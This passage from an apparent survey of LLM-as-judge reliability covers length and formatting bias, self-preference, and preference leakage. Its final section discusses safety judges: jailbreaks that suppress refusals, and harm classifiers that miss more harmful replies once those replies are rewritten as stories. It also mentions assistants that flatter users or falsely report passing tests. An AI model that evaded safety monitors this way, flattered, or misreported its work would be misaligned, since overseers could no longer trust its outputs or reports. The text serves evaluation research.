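Developers can also still move the length-controlled score by changing how much a model writes. In the first table above, the verbose instruction raised Claude 2.1's length-controlled win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%, about the same as GPT-4's 30.2% under the standard prompt. GPT-4's own rate differed by 12 points between the concise and verbose instructions, much more than the differences researchers usually look for between variants of one model. Part of this change may be legitimate, because asking for detail can bring out useful content that a short answer omits. But researchers who compare a variant trained to write long answers with one trained to write short ones cannot assume that the correction has removed the whole effect of length.

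Researchers use the length-controlled win rate to compare training methods. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu, et al., 2024) reports it for models trained on four preference datasets with five training objectives. The paper also reports accuracy on another benchmark, MixEval-Hard, so its conclusions do not depend on the win rate alone.

Equal length may also be the wrong comparison, because users receive the answer the model wrote, not a hypothetical one of the baseline's length. The concise GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% before the correction and 41.9% after it. If its short answers left out things readers needed, the correction gave it credit for information it never provided. Dubois and colleagues list the equal-length assumption as a limitation. The corrected score helps show whether a training method improved anything besides length, while the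 raw win rate shows which answers the judge prefers as written. A large gap between the two is a reason to have people read some of the answers.

Hu and colleagues control for length without regression. Their version of the benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has reference answers of several lengths for each prompt, and the judge compares the model's answer with the reference in the same length range. In one of their examples, a model had to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a rambling answer to the much shorter AlpacaEval reference, while people preferred the reference. When the reference was also long, GPT-4 Turbo and people agreed. The method records the judge's actual choice between two answers instead of estimating it with a formula. However, a variant that rambles on easy questions is compared only with references that also ramble, so the method does not penalize the unnecessary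 length.

The evidence for the length-controlled win rate comes from one judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and from fairly simple English instructions. Researchers who switch judges have to refit the regression, because another judge may respond to length differently.

Length control also doesn't correct for formatting bias. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding other biases to the regression as extra terms. For formatting, the researcher could add the difference in the number of list items and set it to zero along with the length term. Lists usually make answers longer, so the regression may not separate the two effects well. This does little harm if both terms are set to zero, but the individual coefficients may not be reliable measures of each bias.

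### Length and formatting in five newer judges

The 2026 paper *Judging the Judges* measured length and formatting bias in judges released in 2024 and 2025. The tests, run between April and June 2025, used 50 questions about mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions.

In the formatting test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each answer in two versions with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and the judge saw each pair in both orders. In the length test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 by elaborating without adding facts. An unbiased judge should declare a tie in both tests. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the markdown or longer version minus the share on which it prefers the other version. It ranges from −1 to +1, and 0 means no bias.

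Another test compared 25 thorough answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length. Here the longer answer was better, so a judge that ignored length should still prefer it for its content.

| Judge (tested in 2025) | Formatting bias | Length bias | Preferred the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
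| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Formatting bias was larger than length bias for every judge except Llama 3.3 70B, although the paper claims that it was larger for all five. On length, Gemini and Llama preferred the padded answers, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the short ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference.

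The negative scores are weak evidence that any judge prefers shorter answers. With 50 pairs and no ties, a score near zero has a standard error of about 0.14, so neither Claude's −0.12 nor GPT-4o's −0.04 is clearly different from zero. Both length-bias scores became positive, +0.14 for Claude and +0.28 for GPT-4o, when the prompt asked for criterion scores and step-by-step reasoning and the judge saw each pair in both orders. In 16 of the 50 pairs, Gemini's "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so the longer answer in those pairs was not the padded one. A length correction fitted to one judge may therefore be wrong for another judge, or for the same judge with a different prompt.

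Markdown could improve technical answers, since headings and lists make them easier to scan, and the results by topic give some support to this idea. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown on every mathematics and factual question (+1.00) but showed no preference in creative writing (0.00), where GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45). Each score is based on only 20 judgments.

Two annotators, one of them the paper's author, also judged 30 of the formatting pairs and preferred markdown in 57% of their verdicts. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so they had little shared preference. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%. The human share has a margin of error of about 13 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far outside that margin, but Llama is only just outside it, and a larger group of readers could change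 the comparison with Llama.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did not reduce length bias. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed most with human votes on MT-Bench under the combined method, which used criteria, reasoning and both answer orders (69.5%, compared with 58.0% for a simple prompt). However, its formatting bias rose slightly with this method, to 0.73, so choosing a judging prompt by agreement with people would have led to more formatting bias.

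The paper recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Converting everything to plain text is easy and works for any judge, but the judge no longer sees tables and code blocks that users may find helpful. It therefore suits comparisons where the researcher is not trying to improve layout.

### When the worse answer is longer or better formatted

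In the tests above, the correct verdict on each biased pair was usually a tie. Bias does more damage when it makes a judge choose the worse answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark JudgeBiasBench in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* to measure this for twelve biases, including length and formatting (which they call beauty bias).

Zhou and colleagues started with pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote both answers in each pair. To test formatting, for example, it removed attractive formatting from the better answer and added it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the rewritten pairs, and they discarded those for which it no longer preferred the answer people had chosen. This left 291 pairs for length and 304 for formatting.

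Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, covers only the pairs that the judge got right before the rewrite:

bias sensitivity rate = verdicts that changed from right to wrong / verdicts that were right before

The restriction is meant to separate bias from inability to tell which answer is better, since a judge that lacked this ability from the start had no correct verdict for bias to change.

| Judge (2026 test; all released by 2025) | Length | Formatting | All biases tested |
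|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 10.2% |

Newer and larger judges lost far fewer correct verdicts than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but length and formatting remained among their weak points. The length cue made o4-mini lose more than twice as many correct verdicts as the formatting cue did, while the reverse was true for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

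However, the rate overstates bias because some verdicts would change after any rewrite. Across all twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts and corrected 291 wrong ones, a net loss of 93 out of 4,504. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 and corrected 118. Most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's changes went in the direction that bias predicts, but a large part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's may have been ordinary instability.

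Accuracy on the original pairs poorly predicted these weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues also tested reward models, including two based on Llama 3.1 8B that chose the right answer almost equally often before the rewrite (83.1% and 83.0%). After the rewrite, one lost 23.3% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 11.4%. A model could learn to exploit such a weakness during training even if the reward model had passed an ordinary accuracy test.

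They then trained judges to resist the biases. GPT-4o wrote extra wrong answers that contained subtle errors and emphasised one misleading feature, such as length. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to choose the correct answer over these. Its bias sensitivity rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after the same training without the misleading examples.

The trained judge may also have learned to penalize the features themselves. It chose correctly on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the rewritten ones, which were meant to be harder. In the rewritten pairs for length and formatting, the longer or better-formatted answer is always the worse one, so a judge could do well by marking such answers down, but it might then reject good answers for being long. On four general benchmarks, the trained judge's agreement with known correct preferences stayed close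 to that of the judge trained without misleading examples, though it was 3.7 points lower on JudgeBench. These results suggest that any such problem is not severe, but they do not rule out a mild one.

### Asking a judge to check its own verdict

Researchers who use a commercial model through an interface cannot train the judge. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that require only extra prompting. In bias-aware prompting, the judge is warned about a particular bias before it compares the answers. In self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict as usual, analyses whether the bias influenced it, and then decides again.

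The judges tested were Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. The length and formatting tests each used 500 pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, with one correct answer in each pair. For the formatting test, another model added equations, step headings and labels to the wrong answer and reduced the correct answer to plain text. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

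| Judge (2026) and bias | Ordinary prompt | Bias-aware prompt | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, length | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B, length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, formatting | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B, formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

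Warning the judge did not help with these two biases, and accuracy fell slightly in five of the six cases. Self-debiasing, in which the judge checks itself, helped in all six. On the length pairs, Gemma 4 made 118 mistakes with the ordinary prompt and 42 with self-debiasing. Claude Opus 4.6's mistakes fell from 30 to 7, and gpt-oss-120b's only from 25 to 21.

Part of the gain might come from simply looking at the mathematics twice. Yin and colleagues tested a version for Claude Opus 4.6 in which the second pass mentioned bias in general without naming a type. On the length pairs, accuracy was 94.0% with the ordinary prompt, 94.8% with the general version, and 98.6% when the second pass named length bias. On the formatting pairs, the general version was no better than the ordinary prompt. For these biases, the researcher therefore has to know which one to name. A version that described all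 seven biases in the study reached 97.8% on length but did not improve accuracy on formatting.

A separate model trained to detect bias did well on length but made all three judges worse on formatting, which its training had not covered. Gemma 4's accuracy on the formatting pairs fell from 91.2% to 88.6%.

Mathematics problems suit self-debiasing because a judge can work out the right answer and ignore everything else. A judge can't calculate which of two travel posts of different lengths is better, and Yin and colleagues leave such open-ended tasks for future work. The length and formatting pairs also share a weakness with JudgeBiasBench, since a judge that always chose the shorter or plainer answer would score very highly. To test whether self-debiasing goes too far, a researcher could add pairs in which the longer answer is more complete, as in the test with the cut answers. If the second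 pass makes a judge reject the more complete answers, it has replaced a bias toward longer answers with a bias toward shorter ones.

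## Whether judges favour their own text

A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own text, or text from its model family, more than the quality justifies. Early papers call this self-enhancement bias. It is hard to measure because a judge can choose its own answer for several reasons, and each needs a different test. For example, a judge that prefers markdown will also prefer answers from models that write in markdown, and it may be one of those models.

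| Why a judge might choose its own answer | Test that isolates the reason |
|---|---|
| It wrote the answer | Replace the answer with an equally good one from an unrelated model |
| Its model family wrote the answer | Compare equally good answers from related and unrelated models |
| The prompt says that it wrote the answer | Keep the answer and change the label |
| The answer is better | Use questions whose correct answers are known |

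A single experiment could separate all four reasons if it used answers of known quality and varied both the real author (the judge, a related model or an unrelated one) and the author named in the prompt. The main studies each vary only some of these factors.

### Bias or a better answer

Zheng and colleagues (2023) compared the win rates that language-model judges and people gave six models on MT-Bench. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the judges were biased towards their own text.

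A model can rate its own answers higher than people do without favouring its own text. Suppose a strong model gives the better answer on 90% of prompts. People who pick the worse answer 15% of the time would give it a win rate of 0.90 × 85% + 0.10 × 15% = 78%. A judge that picks the worse answer 5% of the time would give it 86%. If the judge is that same model, it rates itself 8 percentage points higher than people do only because it makes fewer mistakes.

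In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) looked for a mechanism behind self-preference. They found a linear correlation between how well a model recognised its own summaries of news articles and how strongly it preferred them. This suggests that judges respond to authorship, but there is no single correct summary of an article, so the preferred summaries may also have been better.

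Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested self-preference on tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), MMLU and a set of programming problems. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Models that solved more problems chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tasks. They were also more accurate judges.

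Much of this preference was justified. Chen and colleagues looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in such a pair on MATH500, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because the model's own answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose its answer is correct in 960 of 1,000 pairs and it chooses that answer every time. If it also chooses its own answer in about 34 of the 40 pairs where that answer is wrong, it is mistaken in only 34 of the 994 pairs where it chooses its own answer.

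The 86% matters more to a researcher who wants to find the few prompts on which a new variant beats the judge. But it does not prove that the judge favours its own text, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may fail to recognise the correct solution regardless of who wrote the wrong one.

### Comparing a judge's errors with other models' errors

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, according to an answer key or to other language models, and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with another model's, which had also lost to the same rival, and measured the probability that the judge voted for the replacement. The difference between the two probabilities is how much more the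 judge favours its own losing answers than another model's.

They applied this control to the set-ups of four earlier papers, including the two above, with 16 models and nine datasets. The table shows some of the results. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Judge and task (2026 test) | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer, points | Questions |
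|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 42.4% | +3.1 | 690 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, but about half of the combinations of judge and dataset still showed a statistically significant preference. The paper's abstract is easy to misread because it says that the 51% of examples that stay significant cover 89.6% of the self-preference. The main text and the results for individual models support reading 89.6% as the share that the control explains.

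The result reversed on the summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 was now less likely to vote for a worse summary when the summary was its own than when it was another model's. This reversal depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were worse, and GPT-5 may have had preferences of its own.

The remaining bias was concentrated in larger models and in certain tasks. A judge could favour its own wrong answer because it repeats the same mistake when judging. If it calculates 34 when the answer is 43, it will mark any solution ending in 34 as correct. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacement answers with the same wrong result as the judge's. The estimates were less precise but consistent with the main ones, so repeated mistakes probably do not explain all of the remaining preference.

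### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

Open questions have no answer key, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant by using scores from other models. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with other models' answers that counted as equally good, seeing each pair in both orders.

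Their measure is a difference between two shares:

self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders − share of pairs between other models in which it picks a designated answer in both orders

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, 30.7 percentage points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, 22.9 percentage points below its baseline of 42.2%. Only 13 of the 20 chose the higher-scoring answer at least 80% of the time when the scores differed by 2.5 points or more. Of those 13, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly favoured others' answers, and three showed no clear preference.

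Subtracting the baseline can only partly remove general preferences for length or style, though Yang and colleagues argue that it removes them. The designated answer in each pair is arbitrary, so a judge should pick it in about half of the pairs where its verdicts are consistent. LongCat's baseline of 43.4% therefore means that it chose the same winner in both orders on roughly 87% of pairs. The subtraction corrects for inconsistent verdicts, but a judge that favours long answers and also writes them will still pick its own more often than an arbitrary one. LongCat's +0.307 could come from its preference for a certain style, and Claude's −0.229 could mean that it prefers a style unlike its own. The study also does not separate a judge's preference for its own text from a preference for text by models in its family.

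The equal scores are approximate too. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the threshold for calling two answers equal. Three people sorted a set of cases chosen to be hard by quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification of pairs 79.8% of the time.

### Labels that name the author

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a cue by having models select text instead of writing it. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients and asked each to choose the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. The models' choices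 still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores. The gap was +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and +0.86 for GPT-5.5, while Grok 4.3 (−0.67) and one Qwen model (−0.90) scored their own lower. But almost every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections near the top. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for each judge's strictness and each selector's quality, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The average self-preference after these changes was +0.003 points.

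Individual judges can be biased even when the average bias is near zero. In an analysis of all ten judges that let the effect vary by judge, the average was again not significant, but the spread between judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points. This agrees with the twenty-model study, in which the biases ran in both directions.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. They then showed the judge each selection under two labels, "your own selection" and the work of "another language model", one of which was true and the other false. Labelling a selection as the judge's own instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 points, while who had really made it had no significant effect. The pairing partly guarantees that real authorship would have little effect, because it matched selections on the judge's earlier scores.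 It doesn't explain the effect of the label, because the judge scored the same selection under both labels.

All ten judges scored selections higher with the self-label than with the other-label. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised the score for a self-label and lowered it for an other-label. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised scores for the self-label, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered scores for the other-label. The effect was weaker on research proposals, which the judges scored from 1 to 10. A self-label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

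### Self-preference with rubrics

The bias remains when judges score answers against a rubric instead of comparing their own answer directly with another model's. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges, mostly models from 2025, on criteria that a program can check. These were instructions from IFEval prompts, such as avoiding commas, and hidden tests for programming problems in LiveCodeBench.

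They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. Their measure is

ratio = error rate on the judge's own answers / average error rate on answers from unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most of the intervals included 1. The ratios on LiveCodeBench were much larger, at 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 20.2 for GPT-5. Large ratios are partly due to small denominators. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failing code and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20, even though it judges other models' code very well.

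GPT-5's mistakes may also have been mostly on hard problems, where any judge would struggle. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately the 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group and between 7 and 15 in the other three. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty explained some of that model's apparent bias. GPT-5 may still overlook a bug for the same reason that it wrote it, and grouping by average difficulty does not rule this out.

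HealthBench has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five judges from different families, and subtracted each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 still scored its own responses 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the vote did, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored its own 1.5 points higher, though it had the strongest bias against its own text in the study by Yang and colleagues. A judge's self-preference on one task therefore does not reliably predict its self-preference on another.

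The evidence that judges favour models from their own family is weaker than it looks. Gemma 3 27B gave Gemma 3 4B a bonus of 4.4 points, but judges from other families also overrated it, Qwen3 30B by 4.9 points and Llama 4 Scout by 3.2. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, both from OpenAI, each scored the other about two points lower than the majority vote did.

On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than with rubrics, though Pombal and colleagues tested this only with open models. On HealthBench, it was stronger for criteria that describe mistakes to avoid and for subjective criteria such as communication.

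### When a variant learned from the judge's family

Researchers rarely ask a judge to grade its own answers. More often, they train a smaller model on answers written by a strong model, then have the strong model judge the result. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 sampled prompts, then trained one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers judged the trained variants against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

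Li and colleagues summarise the results for each pair of variants in a preference leakage score. Let p be the win rate that GPT-4o gives the variant trained on its answers against the variant trained on Gemini's, and q the win rate that Gemini gives the same variant. Their formula simplifies to

leakage score = (p − q) / ((p + q)(2 − p − q))

If the two judges' win rates average 50%, the denominator is 1 and the score equals the gap between the rates. Otherwise the score is somewhat larger than the gap.

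| Two judges, also the sources of the training data (2024 models) | Mistral-7B variants | Qwen2.5-14B variants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 23.6% could mean that GPT-4o gives the variant trained on its answers a win rate of 62% while Gemini gives it 38%. A researcher choosing between the two datasets would then pick the GPT-4o data if GPT-4o were the judge and the Gemini data if Gemini were. The experiment has no human votes, so it cannot show which judge is closer to what people prefer. The score near zero for GPT-4o and Llama means that they agreed about their two variants, but it doesn't prove that both are fair, because they may have agreed because they share some preferences.

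The leakage depended on how closely the judge was related to the source of the data. Li and colleagues measured this with the Mistral-7B variants:

| Source of the variants' training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same company | 2.8% |

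The judges in the last row were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are weaker than the other judges. Noisy verdicts would also lower the score, so distance within the family may not be the only cause.

Leakage also depended on the training method. The leakage score was 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning on the judge's answers, 5.2% after direct preference optimisation on pairs the judge had ranked, and −2.7% with four of the judge's answers placed in the prompt. When Li and colleagues mixed the judge's answers with other data, leakage rose with the proportion of the judge's answers, and they found no safe threshold.

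The judges favoured their own variants without being able to recognise them: when Li and colleagues asked them to identify those variants' answers, they did about as well as guessing. The answers did carry traces of their source, because a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three variants' answers apart 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Much of the leakage therefore seems to come from the judge's preference for a style and formatting that the variant learned from the judge's answers. The leakage was smallest on mathematics questions and larger on writing and programming.

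### Whether the bias changes a ranking

In the AlpacaEval study by Dubois and colleagues (2024), three judges ranked five models in much the same order. This is the best evidence that judges don't seriously favour their own text, since the orders should have differed more if each judge had a strong bias of this kind.

The test is reassuring for comparisons of clearly different models, but five models are too few to reveal a small bias. A judge that ranked itself one place too high would still have a rank correlation of 0.9 with the unbiased order, and a 5-point bonus could not reorder models that are 15 points apart. On Arena-Hard, which has more models and smaller gaps between them, switching the judge did reverse the order of some models.

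Even a small bonus can decide a comparison between variants of one model. The Dubois test also did not include models trained on a judge's answers, for which *Preference Leakage* found gaps of up to about 28 points.

### Other judges, panels and hidden authorship

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a model family that supplied none of the training data. This removes the direct link between the judge and the data, but developers often do not disclose what they trained on, so a judge from another company may still have learned from the same source. The agreement between GPT-4o and Llama also shows that judges from different companies can agree without either being neutral. Researchers comparing data from two model families should at least check whether the result holds with a judge from a third.

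A panel reduces the influence of any one judge. Suppose one judge's bias raises a variant's win rate by 12 points when it judges alone. On a three-judge panel with majority voting, its vote matters only when the other two disagree. If they disagree on half the prompts, the panel's win rate rises by 6 points. On a five-judge panel where the other four each vote independently for the variant half the time, the biased vote is decisive 37.5% of the time, and the increase falls to 4.5 points. Adding judges therefore reduces one judge's bias without removing it, but does not reduce a preference that all the judges share.

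Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges from five families on IFEval. The vote was at least as accurate as each member and had less self-preference, though some remained. The judges' quality mattered more than the variety of families, so adding a weak judge only for variety may not help much. Dropping criteria on which the judges often disagreed also reduced the bias, but this may remove the hardest criteria.

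Hiding authorship works against labels, and it costs nothing. A judging prompt should not say which model wrote an answer, least of all when the judge itself did. But the variants in *Preference Leakage* were already anonymous, and hiding names cannot hide a style. Rewriting all the answers in one style goes further, but the evidence for it conflicts. It roughly halved the leakage score for GPT and Gemini, yet when Li and colleagues tested paraphrasing against human votes, it did not help. In that test, GPT-4 judged pairs that included an answer from Vicuna, Alpaca or another model that they considered its student. They measured

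error bias = share of the student's true losses that the judge counts as wins − share of its true wins that the judge counts as losses

Error bias was 17.8 points with an ordinary prompt, 18.7 with paraphrased answers and 18.3 with a prompt meant to prevent the bias. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of labelled examples lowered it to 7.3. If people prefer each model equally often, half of the error bias is added to the student's win rate, so the adjustment reduced that inflation from about 9 points to about 4. The test did not include unrelated models for comparison, so some of the 17.8 points may come from other errors, such as a preference for longer answers.

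Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict has produced mixed results. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, who controlled for judge quality, found no consistent improvement, and Qwen models sometimes got worse. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes raised self-preference slightly. They had more success with a prompt that makes the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then takes the majority. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in four judges that had strongly favoured themselves. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, and the other three judges improved much less.

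## Judges in safety experiments

Researchers also use judges to measure how post-training changes what an assistant refuses to do and how honest it is. Zheng and colleagues (2023) wrote that their study emphasised helpfulness and largely neglected safety, but they expected similar methods to work for honesty and harmlessness with a different judging prompt.

Judges in safety work mostly check whether a model complied with a harmful request, refused a harmless one, flattered the user, or deceived someone. Harmful compliance and needless refusal are usually visible in the request and the reply. Flattery is harder to grade because a judge can't tell whether praise for a business plan is excessive without assessing the plan. A judge checking for deception needs the information the model had. If a coding assistant reports that all tests passed, for example, the judge needs the test log to tell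 whether that was a lie.

### From refusal phrases to graded answers

A common early method was to search each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Replies that contained one counted as refusals, and all others counted as harmful. As a result, an apology followed by dangerous instructions counted as safe, while vague or incoherent text that would help nobody counted as harmful.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, replaced phrase matching with a rubric that scores refusal and usefulness separately. Their benchmark has 313 requests that the major model providers prohibit, in six categories including violence, disinformation and non-violent crime. GPT-4o-mini reads the request and the reply, reasons about them, and gives three grades. The first is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not. The other two rate how specific and how convincing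 the reply is, from 1 to 5, and a program rescales them to between 0 and 1. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0 however detailed it is. A reply that doesn't refuse and is rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875. Because the formula averages the two ratings, a fluent reply with no specific information can score up to 0.5, which is a weakness.

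To check the rubric against human judgment, Souly and colleagues had five raters score 1,361 replies that four models gave to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. They took the median rating for each reply and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. The table compares several automatic graders with these ratings. The last column shows how well each grader ranked the jailbreaks by effectiveness against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

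| Grader (2024) | Average bias | Average error | Average error where people saw some harm | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with one harm scale | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier (Llama 2 13B) | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric (GPT-4o-mini) | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

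Phrase matching overstated harm by almost half the scale and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks best at suppressing refusals also made the models' answers worse, even on harmless exam questions. This likely explains both errors, because a grader that looks only for refusals gives its highest scores to some of the least useful replies.

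The moderation tool had a lower average error than GPT-4 with one harm scale, although it missed most of the harm. The error figures imply that people scored only about a quarter of the replies above zero, so a tool that rarely flags anything is close to correct on the rest.

Researchers still use the rubric with the same judge model. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran it on GPT-4o-mini and counted any score above zero as a failure.

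### Error rates and the effect of style

A safety judge can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors for four open models trained to detect harmful content, using 100 replies, half of which a majority of three people had labeled harmful. Another model then rewrote every reply as a story while keeping its meaning. An annotator who had not seen the judges' verdicts gave the rewritten replies the same labels as the originals.

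| Judge (2025 test) | Harmful replies missed, original | Harmful replies missed, as a story | Harmless replies flagged, original | Harmless replies flagged, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each percentage is based on 50 replies, so WildGuard's increase is five replies. The HarmBench classifier's increase, from 6 missed replies to 18, is harder to attribute to chance. A bullet-point version had little effect on any judge.

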